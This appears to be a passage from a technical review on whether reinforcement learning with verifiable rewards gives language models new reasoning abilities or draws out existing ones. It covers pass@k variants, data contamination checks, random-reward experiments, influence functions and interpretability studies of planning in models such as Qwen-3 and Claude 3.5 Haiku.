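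### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models catch up largely because pass@k counts an attempt as correct even when flawed reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. The formula is the same, except that *c* is now the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

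The researchers compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL version, on five sets of problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model graded each one several times. The researchers reported results under three rules, which required a solution to pass at least one, a majority or all of its gradings.

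On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the RL model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k*. AIME 2025 is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and AMC23, RL made little difference because the base model also quickly found sound solutions. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because DAPO's training set contained only math problems with whole-number answers.

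This training rewards only the final answer. To explain why it can still improve the reasoning, Wen and colleagues assume that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound and 90% of those end in the right answer, compared with 10% of the flawed ones. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The RL algorithm compares each reward with this average. Sound solutions score 0.64 above it on average and flawed ones 0.16 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The argument fails where a faulty shortcut gets the right answer just as often, and it covers only the training problems.

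These results weaken the claim that the base model can solve everything its RL version can, but they don't show that RL taught the reasoning from nothing. A base model that writes a sound solution once in 5,000 attempts on average would have only an 18% chance of producing one in 1,024. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 had already risen noticeably within 20 steps, which fits RL drawing out an existing ability better than it fits RL teaching a new one. The results are also somewhat uncertain because the grading required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a terse but valid solution could fail, and because the main comparison used only one pair of models.

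### Training for longer

RL might also need to run longer to produce anything new. The best-known attempt at longer training is ProRL, which Liu and colleagues (2025) presented as expanding what a model can solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports that the first version ran for 2,000 RL steps and the second for 3,000. The second version was trained on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. To keep the model exploring, ProRL limits how far the model can drift from a reference copy of itself and periodically updates that copy.

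In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared both versions with the model ProRL started from. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL. The team sampled up to 16,384 answers per question and tracked each question separately, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Of 3,404 questions, the second version and the starting model both solved 2,388. The second version alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

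Most of the improvement was in how often the model succeeded. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right on 96% of single attempts and the starting model on 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

On three puzzle tasks, ProRL did keep its lead at the largest *k* tested. Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations. RL may have taught the model to combine steps it could already do some of the time, as the composition account predicts. Or it may have taught the answer format, since ProRL had trained on this family of puzzles and the starting model often wrote answers in a form the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues cleaned up such answers before counting, for example by deleting the spaces in "k h g a g h k", but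 they may have missed some.

Other studies have found that RL can teach a model to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After RL, the model could solve some of them, but the total number of problems it could solve fell because it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. By contrast, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model contains. Both papers could be right if the base model already had a very small chance of solving the newly solved problems.

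The checkpoint that RL starts from also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32, and the RL that followed slightly lowered it. The direct RL result is some of the most relevant evidence here because the model had no earlier post-training, but 32 attempts are too few to distinguish a new ability from one the model already had but rarely showed. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model with RL, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. For agents that use tools, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports one category of task in which the RL-trained model's lead grew with *k*.

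### Finishing, reliability and reach

A gain in pass@1 can come from several changes at once. Yang's study, published in October 2026, separates three of them in 20 released RL models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. It compares each one with the model from which its developers started, using eight attempts per problem:

- *Finishing* is the gain from completing more answers within the token budget.
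- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often in the answers that the model completes.
- *Reach* is the RL model's score on problems where the starting model completed all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

The subtraction in reach allows for chance, since either model can miss a problem eight times that it sometimes solves. Outside the problems that the starting model leaves unsolved, let *f* be the share of attempts that a model completes and *a* its accuracy on those. Then

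$$\text{finishing} = (f_{\text{RL}} - f_{\text{start}})\,a_{\text{RL}}, \qquad \text{reliability} = f_{\text{start}}\,(a_{\text{RL}} - a_{\text{start}}).$$

If *f* rises from 50% to 90% and *a* from 60% to 70%, the score rises from 30% to 63%. Finishing accounts for 28 points of the 33-point gain and reliability for 5. In the full calculation, Yang adds to reliability the amount that reach subtracts, so the three parts sum to the total change.

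Five of the models show how much the mix varies on a set of 300 physics problems. The budgets are those of each model's own RL training or close to them, and the last four columns are in percentage points:

| RL model | Token budget | Answers completed, before and after RL | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version | 8,000 | 45% → 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
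| JustRL-DeepSeek | 16,000 | 82% → 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
| DeepMath | 24,000 | 94% → 99% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24,000 | 98% → 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |
| QuestA | 24,000 | 98% → 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |

With tight budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing the answer accounted for 82% of the change across models. Much of that gain disappears if the starting model can write more tokens. On problems where RL had helped at 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when they could write 64,000 tokens. Sixteen of the 20 RL models had trained with budgets that their starting models rarely exceeded, and all 16 became more reliable on physics.

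Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points for any model on any of four problem sets, two in physics and two in mathematics. Yang also checked 144 physics cases in which only the RL model had succeeded and the starting model had completed eight answers, all wrong. Yang sampled the starting model 56 more times on 121 of these cases, and it solved 87 of them. Yang then drew new samples from both models on the remaining 34, and in 22 the RL model was no longer the only one to succeed. In nine of the last 12, the answers differed only in form, such as 0.000225 g and 0.225 mg, which left three real differences. Yang read the other 23 cases without resampling and found two more, so 5 of the 144 cases (3.5%) were real differences.

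A further check suggests that the RL model is more reliable at using steps the starting model could already write. Yang took 40 problems that the starting model solved in one to four of its eight attempts and the RL model solved more often. For each problem, a language model compared a correct answer from the RL model with a wrong one from the starting model and identified the step that made the difference. It found such a step in 26 cases, and in all 26 the starting model had written that step in other attempts. In 17 of them, the starting model also stated the step in its wrong answer but did not carry it through.

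The strict definition of reach excludes problems that the starting model never solved but on which it ran out of tokens at least once. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain in most of the models Yang examined for this, and about a third in those trained with tight budgets. Counting them would raise ProRL's reach from about zero to 6.7 points. Reach also subtracts the starting model's wins, which could hide new abilities if RL destroyed about as many as it created. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) avoids this by reporting only newly solved problems, though that count is more affected by chance.

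All 20 models started from ones that developers had already trained to reason, often on answers from stronger models. The study is therefore good evidence about what RL adds to such models, but only indirect evidence about pretraining, because the starting models may have learned an ability during that intermediate training. ProRL has the same limitation. The mathematics comparisons by Yue and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues start from base models, but Qwen2.5's developers have not released its training data, which may include worked solutions.

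### When the base model never succeeds

If a base model produces several sound solutions, RL did not have to create the ability from scratch. The model may still be reproducing solutions it saw in training rather than working them out. It may also be unable to use the ability unaided, because pass@k relies on a checker that has the correct answer. A model that writes one correct solution in 256 samples may be unable to identify it.

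If all *n* attempts at a problem fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large, or about 0.3% for 1,024 attempts. For eight attempts the exact limit is 31%, which is why so many of the 144 physics cases disappeared when Yang sampled more. If RL then raises the success rate to 50% on a problem with 1,024 failures, it has multiplied that rate by more than 150. A change in behaviour that large is compatible with elicitation, composition or acquisition.

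The sampling settings can also hide an ability. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which together made up the last 5% of probability. A solution that depends on one of these tokens can never appear, however many answers they sample. A few tokens may matter a lot, since *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) recovered 85% to 100% of an RL model's gain on AIME by replacing tokens in the base model's output. Yang also cites power sampling, which favours answers with a high overall probability under the base model, as a way to reproduce much of RL's gain without RL.

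A higher token limit or a better prompt can also turn failures into successes. Yang tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 160 hard physics problems. With 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 24% of them with a limit of about 12,000 tokens and 44% with about 16,000. In a separate test with eight attempts, it solved 6% of the problems at least partly. This rose to 17.5% when the prompt included a well-chosen question about the physical situation, without the answer. The model had some of the knowledge it needed but did not use it without such a question.

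Failure on many problems that need the same skill is more informative than failure on one. If a base model fails all 1,024 attempts on each of 50 such problems, its average success rate across them is probably below 0.006%. The case that the trained model acquired the skill after pretraining becomes strong if the base model also fails at the separate steps, if hints and a longer budget don't help, and if the tasks lie outside the pretraining data.

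## Check for memorised text and familiar formats

Successes can mislead as much as failures. A base model can answer test problems correctly without having the skill that the test's designers meant to measure. There are three common ways for this to happen, and each needs its own check:

- *The model has seen the item.* It recalls the problem and its answer from the training data. Researchers can cut the problem short and see whether the model completes it word for word, or they can use problems written after the training data ends.
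- *The model knows the format.* Part of its score comes from laying out answers in the way the test expects. Researchers can give it the same problems in several formats.
- *The model follows a pattern that works only on common inputs.* It may know the answers to frequent sums, for example, without having a method for adding. Researchers can change the numbers, rules or wording.

### Unfinished questions and new ones

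One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 40% of the problem, which ends before 2²⁴ appears. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question, about divisors.

The researchers repeated this with whole sets of problems. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly after reading the first 60%:

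| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models could complete many problems from the older contests and none from the two newest sets. This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that the training data included test problems. It also weakens some of the evidence from repeated sampling, because much of that evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models and these older tests. The base model's lead on Minerva is less affected.

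Completing a question does not prove that the model remembered the answer, because it could reproduce the question and then solve it. Some endings are also easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama 3.1 8B completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, which did not exist during its training. A comparison model can show how many completions to expect from guessing. A model may also fail to complete a problem that it saw in paraphrased form.

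Problems written after the training cut-off avoid most of these difficulties, although a new problem can still closely resemble an old one. Wu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 also does well on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, so it has real mathematical ability as well as memorised problems. Yang compared RL models with their starting models on 276 recent contest problems, some newer than every model in the study. Where the starting model finished at least 90% of its answers, RL raised reliability by about eight percentage points on average. RL's gains in reliability are therefore unlikely to be all recall.

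### The same problem in another format

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, which puts conversation markers around each problem. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only restored the score it already had without the template. A fair comparison therefore tests the base model in the prompt format where it scores highest.

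The best format may look irrelevant to the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could substantially raise the initial score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the two tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RL. A different opening raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

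The researchers chose these openings without looking at the correct answers. They collected 20 openings that the base model was fairly likely to write, used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often. Longer answers do not explain the result, since some other openings produced answers twice as long but scored below the unaided model.

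Two fixed tokens contain no information about the problem, so they cannot have taught Olmo-3-7B to solve it. RL seems to have worked in a similar way, raising the probability of this opening from 14% to 65% and changing the model's predictions much less after the first two tokens. The experiment shows that the base model could produce the answers. But an opening can bring out a remembered solution as easily as a general method, so other tests are needed to show how the model produced them.

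### Changed numbers, rules and wording

A model with a general method for adding should be able to add numbers that rarely occur together. Given clear instructions, it should also add correctly in base 8, where 7 + 5 is written 14. A model that relies on common sums should do worse in both cases.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they replaced the numbers in familiar problems, which is evidence that it was not simply recalling the answers. But when they put the same problems into a new story, the model stopped writing Python code, its usual approach. Its choice of strategy seems to depend on the wording, even though the strategy works with new numbers.

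Changes of this kind should keep the difficulty the same. Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a set of randomly generated arithmetic expressions that take 1 to 20 steps. With the chat template, Qwen2.5 models became less accurate as the number of steps rose. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the models had memorised the shorter expressions.

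### Gains from random rewards

If RL mainly brings out skills a model already has, even a bad reward might work. Shao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin toss added 21.4.

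A coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, so the model must have learned most of the mathematics in earlier training. The effect of bad rewards depended heavily on the model, though. They also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, while models from the Llama 3 and OLMo-2 families mostly stayed level or got worse. OLMo-2-7B improved substantially only when the researchers rewarded correct answers.

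Shao and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a habit of writing code. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. RL with bad rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. When the researchers instead made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the habit helps only a model that can already use it well.

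This is what we would expect from elicitation, with RL making a useful habit more common. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also complete more than half of MATH-500 from memory, so RL might have raised the score by making the model more likely to recall stored answers. Under both explanations, the ability to give the right answer came from earlier training, and RL only made the model use it more often. A higher MATH-500 score alone cannot show whether the model is solving the problems or recalling their answers.

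It is also unclear how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the part of the GRPO algorithm that limits how far one update can move a token's probability, here to about 20% either way. Once a token's probability rises past the upper limit, further rewards have no effect, but penalties still pull it back down. Once it falls past the lower limit, further penalties have no effect, but rewards still push it back up. A token with a probability of 85% can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 85% is more than 100%. Clipping can therefore only push its probability up, so tokens that were already likely become more likely.

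Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They calculated that the clipping effect was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal, and their runs often improved when they switched clipping off. The calculation is not decisive, because small updates in a constant direction can add up over hundreds of steps, while random ones partly cancel.

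Their own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to strong models. If *c* of the *G* answers sampled for a problem are correct, random rewards cost the correct answers an average of

$$\frac{c(G-c)}{G}$$

units of credit. With 16 answers, this is 4 when half of them are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. However, the same expression also gives all the credit that accurate rewards would have provided, so on average no useful signal is left. The formula helps to explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not where the improvement comes from.

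### Telling a method from a memory

The best test uses problems whose answers the model cannot have stored. If random rewards bring out a general method, the model should also improve on new problems where that method helps, but if they bring out stored answers, the gain should disappear on those problems.

Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from random rewards disappears on AIME 2025 and RandomCalculation. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 no reward except the one for correct answers added more than 4.5 points, little more than one problem. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on RandomCalculation with correct rewards, it improved steadily and surpassed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave only small, unstable gains on five-step problems and even less on ten-step ones.

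Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the earlier success of random rewards. That is probably right for much of the MATH-500 gain, but RandomCalculation is a different kind of task. Its answers often have many decimal places, so even a general habit that helps with contest problems might not help there.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for recall inside the model. During RL with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. Scaling the activity of certain middle-layer units up or down also strengthened or weakened the gains on contaminated tests. These results support the memory account, but for these experiments the researchers counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right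 afterwards, which would include any problem that RL had helped the model to solve properly. They also included Minerva among the contaminated tests, although Qwen2.5 could complete almost none of its problems.

On LiveMathBench, where Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorisation, accuracy rose slightly. It improved on the same problems whether the reward was correct, wrong or random, which they attribute to better formatting and latent abilities.

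Contamination does not explain every case. Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B and in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, although they report that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. A cleaner test comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, who generated new arithmetic word problems and trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on them. The average gains changed as the model's earlier training went on:

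| Checkpoint | Accuracy before RL | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Early in mid-training | 13.5% | Not listed here | +26.8 points |

A checkpoint from early in pretraining gained less than one point with either reward. So pretraining had prepared the model to learn from correct rewards even though its initial score was still only 2.5%. The large effect of random rewards appeared in mid-training and was erratic. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

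Mao and colleagues also trained the two checkpoints in the table on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the mid-training checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the end-of-pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9. Only the models differed, so they must account for the gap. In another experiment, the researchers replaced every question with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, one run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%.

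These gains cannot come from stored answers to the test problems, but they may still be shallow. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to produce its existing answers more reliably. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. In an abstract revised in February 2026, Shao and colleagues write that such gains on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a bad reward as a control. If the bad reward works nearly as well as the proposed one, the model probably learned little from the proposed one.

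### From influential documents to edited ones

Researchers can also start from a model's answer and look for the training documents that influenced it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

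Measuring influence exactly would mean removing a document and repeating the training. The researchers instead estimated the effect of giving a document *x* slightly more weight:

$$I_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\theta).$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *f* measures how well the model predicts the answer, *L* is the training loss on the document, and *H* describes how the total loss curves as the parameters change. The researchers had to approximate *H*.

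The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, compared with 7.4% and 0% of mathematical questions. Many of the intermediate steps did appear in documents, but those documents did not rank highly. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents often included code or formulas for calculating it. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers.

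This is good early evidence that the models had learned procedures from pretraining and did not look up each answer. It is weaker evidence that they reused those procedures widely, because a document's influence on one type of mathematical problem mostly did not carry over to another. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data and may have missed more influential ones. Fine-tuned versions of the models generated the answers, and the researchers did not examine the fine-tuning data.

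After estimating influence, Wang and colleagues changed the data. In Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay". The researchers replaced that word with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the mid-training. When they made the new model begin its answers with "Chicken", it scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. Beginning answers with "Okay" still worked, probably because it already helped before mid-training. In a second edit, the researchers put "Okay" in front of questions instead. The model trained on that data responded to an "Okay" opening by writing a new question, and its score fell to 0.2%.

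The edits show that training data can determine which words trigger reasoning, but not which documents taught the steps that follow, because the reasoning examples stayed in the data with a new opening word. Identifying those documents would require pretraining models from scratch on chosen data.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Even a model that predicts new cases well may not have learned the rule behind them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. They then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them.

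Their test gives a model a little information about a new task and examines how it extrapolates. A model that had learned Newton's laws should favour predictions that follow them, but this one did not. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions of force, they got a nonsensical law. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and the reason remained unclear.

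One likely reason is that a planet's next position can be predicted from the shape of its orbit, so the model may have been able to reach a low training loss without working out the force. Teoh and colleagues make a similar point about Ptolemy's model of the solar system, which predicted the view from Earth well but implied that the Moon's distance varied by a factor of two. In the corridor example, by contrast, good prediction depended on inferring the agent's goal.

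Vafa and colleagues' result shows that accurate prediction is not enough evidence that a model has learned a general rule. It does not show that language models lack such rules, because the model they studied was trained only on orbits. Finding the relevant quantity with a probe would not be enough evidence of a rule either, since the model may not use that quantity. The test has to include a new task that depends on the rule. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their test also did better after fine-tuning on such tasks.

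### Proofs that no training set contained

AI systems have since solved long-open problems in mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The same month, it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard computing problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction (reported by Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

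These systems could not have copied whole proofs that did not yet exist, so copying cannot fully explain what they do. They may still have recalled many of the techniques they used, and a system that writes a new proof could also recite an old contest problem.

The proofs also do not show which training stage supplied the ability, because the systems that produced them had been through both pretraining and post-training. To credit pretraining, researchers would have to test the base model on the main steps of a proof, including the new construction, and confirm that its developers had not added similar worked examples during mid-training.

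## Look inside the model for plans

A model writing a rhyming line may choose the last word before it begins, or pick a word that fits when it reaches the end. Both processes can produce the same line, so researchers can't tell them apart by sampling repeatedly or changing the test questions, and have to look at the activations.

Researchers usually start with a probe. They run the model on many texts, save the residual stream vector at one layer and position in each, and label every vector with the property they are looking for. Then they fit the probe to most of the vectors, leaving the language model unchanged, and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest.

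Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes to look for rhymes. They gave open models the first lines of 1,200 couplets, let the models write the second lines, and saved the vector *h* at the line break in between. From *h* alone, a probe had to predict the last word of the second line. It gives every token in the vocabulary a probability,

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where training on 1,000 of the couplets sets the numbers in *W* and *b*, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

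The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes that predicted the token eight positions ahead did far better in couplets than in general text, where they did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

### Readable information that the model may not use

The probe's success shows only that the model's activations at the line break contain information about the rhyme. Attention copies information from earlier tokens, and the first line's rhyme word comes just before the break, so information about the word's sound could be present at the break even if no later step uses it.

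Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the simpler example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The model has planned nothing, since it only has to add two each time, but a probe could still predict many of its future tokens because the sequence is predictable.

Even in less regular text, information that helps a model predict the next token may also help with later ones. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call such information breadcrumbs, and distinguish it from information that a model computes only because it will be useful later. To test whether models compute this second kind, they trained models with no incentive to prepare for later tokens. They found little sign of such preparation in models about the size of GPT-2, though it mattered more in larger models.

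Hanna and Ameisen also repeated an earlier probing experiment and added a causal test. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original. The choice may depend on several tokens, or the model may make it later. Phrases like "a small, curious fox" suggest that the model chooses later, since almost any animal could follow "a small, curious".

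### A planned word that changes the article before it

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what an internal state causes. The state must represent a particular later word or concept and meet two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the state causes the model to write that word, at some point beyond the next token.
- *Backward planning*: the state also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

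In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a state for Austin might already be active at "Texas", and removing that state might stop the model from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because "is" follows "Texas" whatever the capital is called.

The choice between "a" and "an" can test both conditions. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a good continuation is "an accountant", and "an" is right only because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 such descriptions, 105 of which call for "an".

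To find a state for "accountant", they used transcoders. Each layer of a transformer contains a block called an MLP, which processes each token position separately. Its units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input *h*, using far more units, nearly all of which are zero on any given text:

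$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each number in *z* is the activation of one feature, and *f* is a simple function that sets many of these activations to zero. Each Qwen-3 transcoder has 163,840 features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and checking which words it makes more likely.

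In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before the model has written the article. They activate other features that promote "an". To test whether this pathway matters, the researchers changed *z* to a new vector *z′* and added *W*<sub>dec</sub>(*z′* − *z*) to the MLP's output. They made two kinds of change:

1. Where a model chose the right article, they set its planning features to zero. The probability of the right article fell, but only in the cases that called for "an".
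2. Where a model chose the wrong article, they multiplied the planning features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where "an" was right, while cases that called for "a" hardly changed.

This asymmetry makes sense because "a" is much more common. A model can write "a" by default but needs a reason to write "an".

Any large change to the activations might disturb the output, so the researchers repeated both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing random features occasionally did harm, but amplifying them did not help, so the amplification result is the more convincing of the two.

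The "accountant" feature might still promote "an" directly, as a word association. The researchers checked this by amplifying the feature while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, and amplification now hurt as often as it helped. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. That explanation is less plausible for a second task, in which the model had to write "there is 1 dog" or "there are 3 dogs", and the results were similar.

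*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tried to replace one planned noun with another in 23 open models. The models answered questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", while a steering vector pushed them from one answer towards the other. In all 23, the choice between "a" and "an" shifted in the expected direction. However, the vector may also push the model towards "a" or "an" directly, not only through the noun.

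A smaller experiment with Gemma3 27B separates the two better. One question asked how many keys were left, and the answer was 3. Steering towards 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt and did not steer, the model never wrote "1", so the steering vector must have carried some information about the number too. But this question was unusually responsive to steering. Across the test questions with the answer 3, steering changed the number only 9% of the time.

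### Results by model size

Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of Qwen-3. All of them handled the common forms, "a" and "are", well. The rarer forms separated the models:

| Parameters | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed | Planning features active in "an" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely or never | Seldom any |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just under half the time | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
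| 8 billion | More often | Always | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Always | Many, whether right or wrong |

The small models could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", so their problem with "is" was not arithmetic. The amplification experiment also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they appear to have the pathway but not to activate it reliably.

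Planning was weaker in Spanish, where a model must choose "el" or "la" to match the next noun. No model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and few planning features were active. This may be because Qwen-3 is less capable in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models

An article comes directly before the noun it depends on, but a rhyme gives a model the chance to plan over a whole line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024, writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

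Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, with "green" injected after a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for a planned word several words ahead. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the method missed some or because Haiku does not always plan.

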